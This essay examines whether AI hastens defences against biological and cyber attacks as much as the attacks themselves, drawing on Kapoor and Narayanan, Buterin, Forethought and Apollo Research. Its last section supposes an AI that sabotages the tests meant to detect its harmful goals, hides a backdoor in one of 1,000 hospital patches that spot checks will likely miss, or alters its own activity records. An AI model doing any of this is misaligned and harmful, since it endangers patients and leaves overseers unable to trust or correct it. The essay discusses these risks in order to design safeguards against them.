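A model can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to agree to it. Kapoor and Narayanan write in a later essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that protecting society requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. They think the US government is bad at this because too many people can block a decision. When they wrote the essay, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures with support from both sides of the AI debate, such as legal protection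 for safety researchers.

Treaties take even longer. Anthropic notes that the systems for verifying earlier arms agreements, and the trust they needed, took decades to build. It adds that more intelligence can't make an election happen sooner.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests ways AI could speed up agreement. Automated negotiators could explore a huge number of possible deals and find the ones that every party prefers to no deal. AI inspectors could check a site without revealing its secrets, which would help with the chip inspections that rival governments now resist. These tools could save a lot of time if governments want an agreement but can't find one or don't trust each other to keep it. They would do little to hurry a government that expects to gain by waiting.

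Faster consent isn't always better, because it takes time to hear objections. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress could push officials into hasty decisions, such as imposing restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

### Do attackers face the same delays?

The economist Charles Jones describes slow steps as weak links in a chain. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that they delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking a single link can do great damage.

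Speeding up only the shortest tasks can help an attacker without making a defence ready any sooner. Suppose a defence needs four tasks that take 1, 2, 12 and 18 months. If different teams do them at the same time, the defence is ready after 18 months. An attacker has four possible routes that take the same times to prepare, but needs only one, so the attack can come after 1 month. If AI halves the two shortest times on each side, the defence still takes 18 months, but the attack can come after about two weeks.

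Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly because a new method first has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. The gains from electric power in factories took nearly 40 years to show in productivity figures, because owners had to redesign their factories first. They also cite a US study that found 40 percent of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

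Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. But AI companies are the least typical adopters. A waterworks with no security staff will probably be closer to the electrification example.

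Kapoor and Narayanan accept that these limits don't protect anyone from attack, because, as they write in their later essay, an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They see more obstacles in biology, where an attacker needs practical skill as well as materials and equipment, which defenders can restrict. On cybersecurity, they argue from history. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and defenders eventually gained more from these tools than attackers did because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

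That history is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such changes have been painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk this time. The older tools also mostly found flaws, and a skilled person still had to build the attack. Current models can build the exploit and attack a whole network, which removes a slow step that used to protect defenders.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more optimistic about defence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario in which one superhuman AI gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are now. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second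 strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate notice of infection threefold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold, for a combined 18-fold cut. Someone with a virus as contagious as measles might otherwise infect 15 others. With all three measures, they would infect 0.8 on average, and the virus would die out. But if only half of transmission happens in places with cleaner air, cleaner air cuts total spread by a factor of only 1.6. The three measures together then cut it about sevenfold, and each person still infects about two others.

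Buterin's symmetry works best against an agent that needs factories, because it has to wait for construction too. It works less well against an agent that only has to break into a network or release a virus, because such an attack could come years before AI can build anything quickly and wouldn't need building owners' permission. Buterin concedes that many of his measures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. He also sets three conditions: the leading AI must not control everyone's physical security, must not be able to disable the defences by hacking, and must not persuade people that they needn't defend themselves.

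His argument also includes a lower standard for defense. If an attack has a good chance of failing even partly, an AI that is already powerful may decide not to risk it. That risk could deter an agent with a lot to lose, but probably not one that expects its operators to shut it down soon.

Forethought, a research group, wants people to develop particular defensive tools sooner. They could collect the data such a tool needs, write tests that measure its performance, or persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for it. The group thinks this could make commercially attractive tools available a few weeks earlier, and neglected ones many months or even years earlier. A small gain can matter if the defence then arrives before the threat it addresses. One organisation can start this work without anyone else's agreement.

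Whether this also helps attackers depends on the tool. A better program for finding software flaws is useful to both sides, while a better screen for DNA orders mostly helps defenders. Slow installation can also cancel the gain. Suppose a threat is due in 10 months and a defensive tool in 12. Developing the tool three months faster would make it available before the threat. But if the tool then takes six months to install, it has to arrive more than eight months early to be in place in time. Forethought therefore also recommends work on barriers outside AI, such as preparing institutions to adopt the tool.

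### Doing the slow steps first

Many of the steps that AI can't shorten can begin before it arrives, because they don't depend on it. In the hospital example, approval takes four of the final six months. If the managers approve emergency installation in advance, the project takes 3.8 months instead of 7.8 from the day the AI becomes available.

Governments and companies can prepare in several ways:

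- **Contracts.** A ministry can agree prices and delivery dates for air filters now and place the order later. A hospital can require its equipment suppliers to test urgent patches within a fixed number of days.
- **Stockpiles.** Respirators are the obvious case, but a power company can also store spare controllers, so that it doesn't have to order them after an attack.
- **Legal authority.** A law can settle who may act when sewage contains an unfamiliar virus, on what evidence and for how long.
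- **Rehearsed procedures.** Staff who have practised installing an emergency patch will find out beforehand which systems nobody has permission to restart.

Kapoor and Narayanan would also pay independent experts to find flaws elsewhere, not just in technology companies' products. Forethought suggests recording examples of good work now, so that people can train and test an AI system on them as soon as one is capable enough.

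Preparation has limits. Nobody can test a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, or install a patch for an unknown flaw. Stockpiles expire, and some work done now will be wasted because a later model could do it cheaply in a day. So it makes sense to spend early money more on equipment and agreements than on analysis.

Emergency powers carry a different risk. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that bypass normal procedures may keep expanding their control over technology. A legislature that passes a law before the emergency at least has time to debate limits and include an end date, whereas an executive order written during an attack is likely to get far less scrutiny.

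### When defenders can't trust their AI

Amdahl's law also implies an incentive to remove people. Suppose AI could do each of ten equally long human steps almost instantly. Handing the first step to AI would make the project about 11 percent faster, but going from two human steps to one would double its speed. The last human check is therefore the most tempting one to drop. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that about 80 percent of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for people. Removing the wait would make such a session five times as fast, while an infinitely fast model would make it at most 1.25 times as fast.

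People already check very little of what AI does inside these companies. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read around 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety lab Apollo Research, fear that a company will unknowingly hand its research to an AI with harmful goals, which could then pass those goals to its successors and sabotage the tests meant to detect them. Even without sabotage, tests may not give enough warning, since standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

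The same could happen in defence. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 patches for hospitals, and staff have time to examine 50 chosen at random. If 20 of the patches are faulty by accident, the staff have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. If the AI has hidden a back door in a single patch, they have a 5 percent chance of finding it. Spot checks can therefore reveal common accidental faults, but they are a poor way to catch an AI that deliberately sabotages very few patches.

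Defenders can require human approval for some actions and not others. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods from safety engineering, such as giving a system only the access it needs, stopping it automatically when it crosses a threshold, and making its actions reversible. A hospital could let an AI disconnect a suspicious laptop at once, since staff can reconnect it, but require a person to approve changes to patient records. Chan and colleagues add that AI can be monitored continuously, which human workers would never accept, and that it leaves much fuller records than they do. Those records help only if the AI can't alter them.

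Defences also differ in how much harm they could do if an agent took them over. Buterin prefers measures that make people harder to hurt over systems that hunt for threats, because a powerful AI could turn a central surveillance system against the people it was built to protect. A simple air filter doesn't have this problem because it has no network connection, and it keeps cleaning the air whatever happens to the AI that helped design it.
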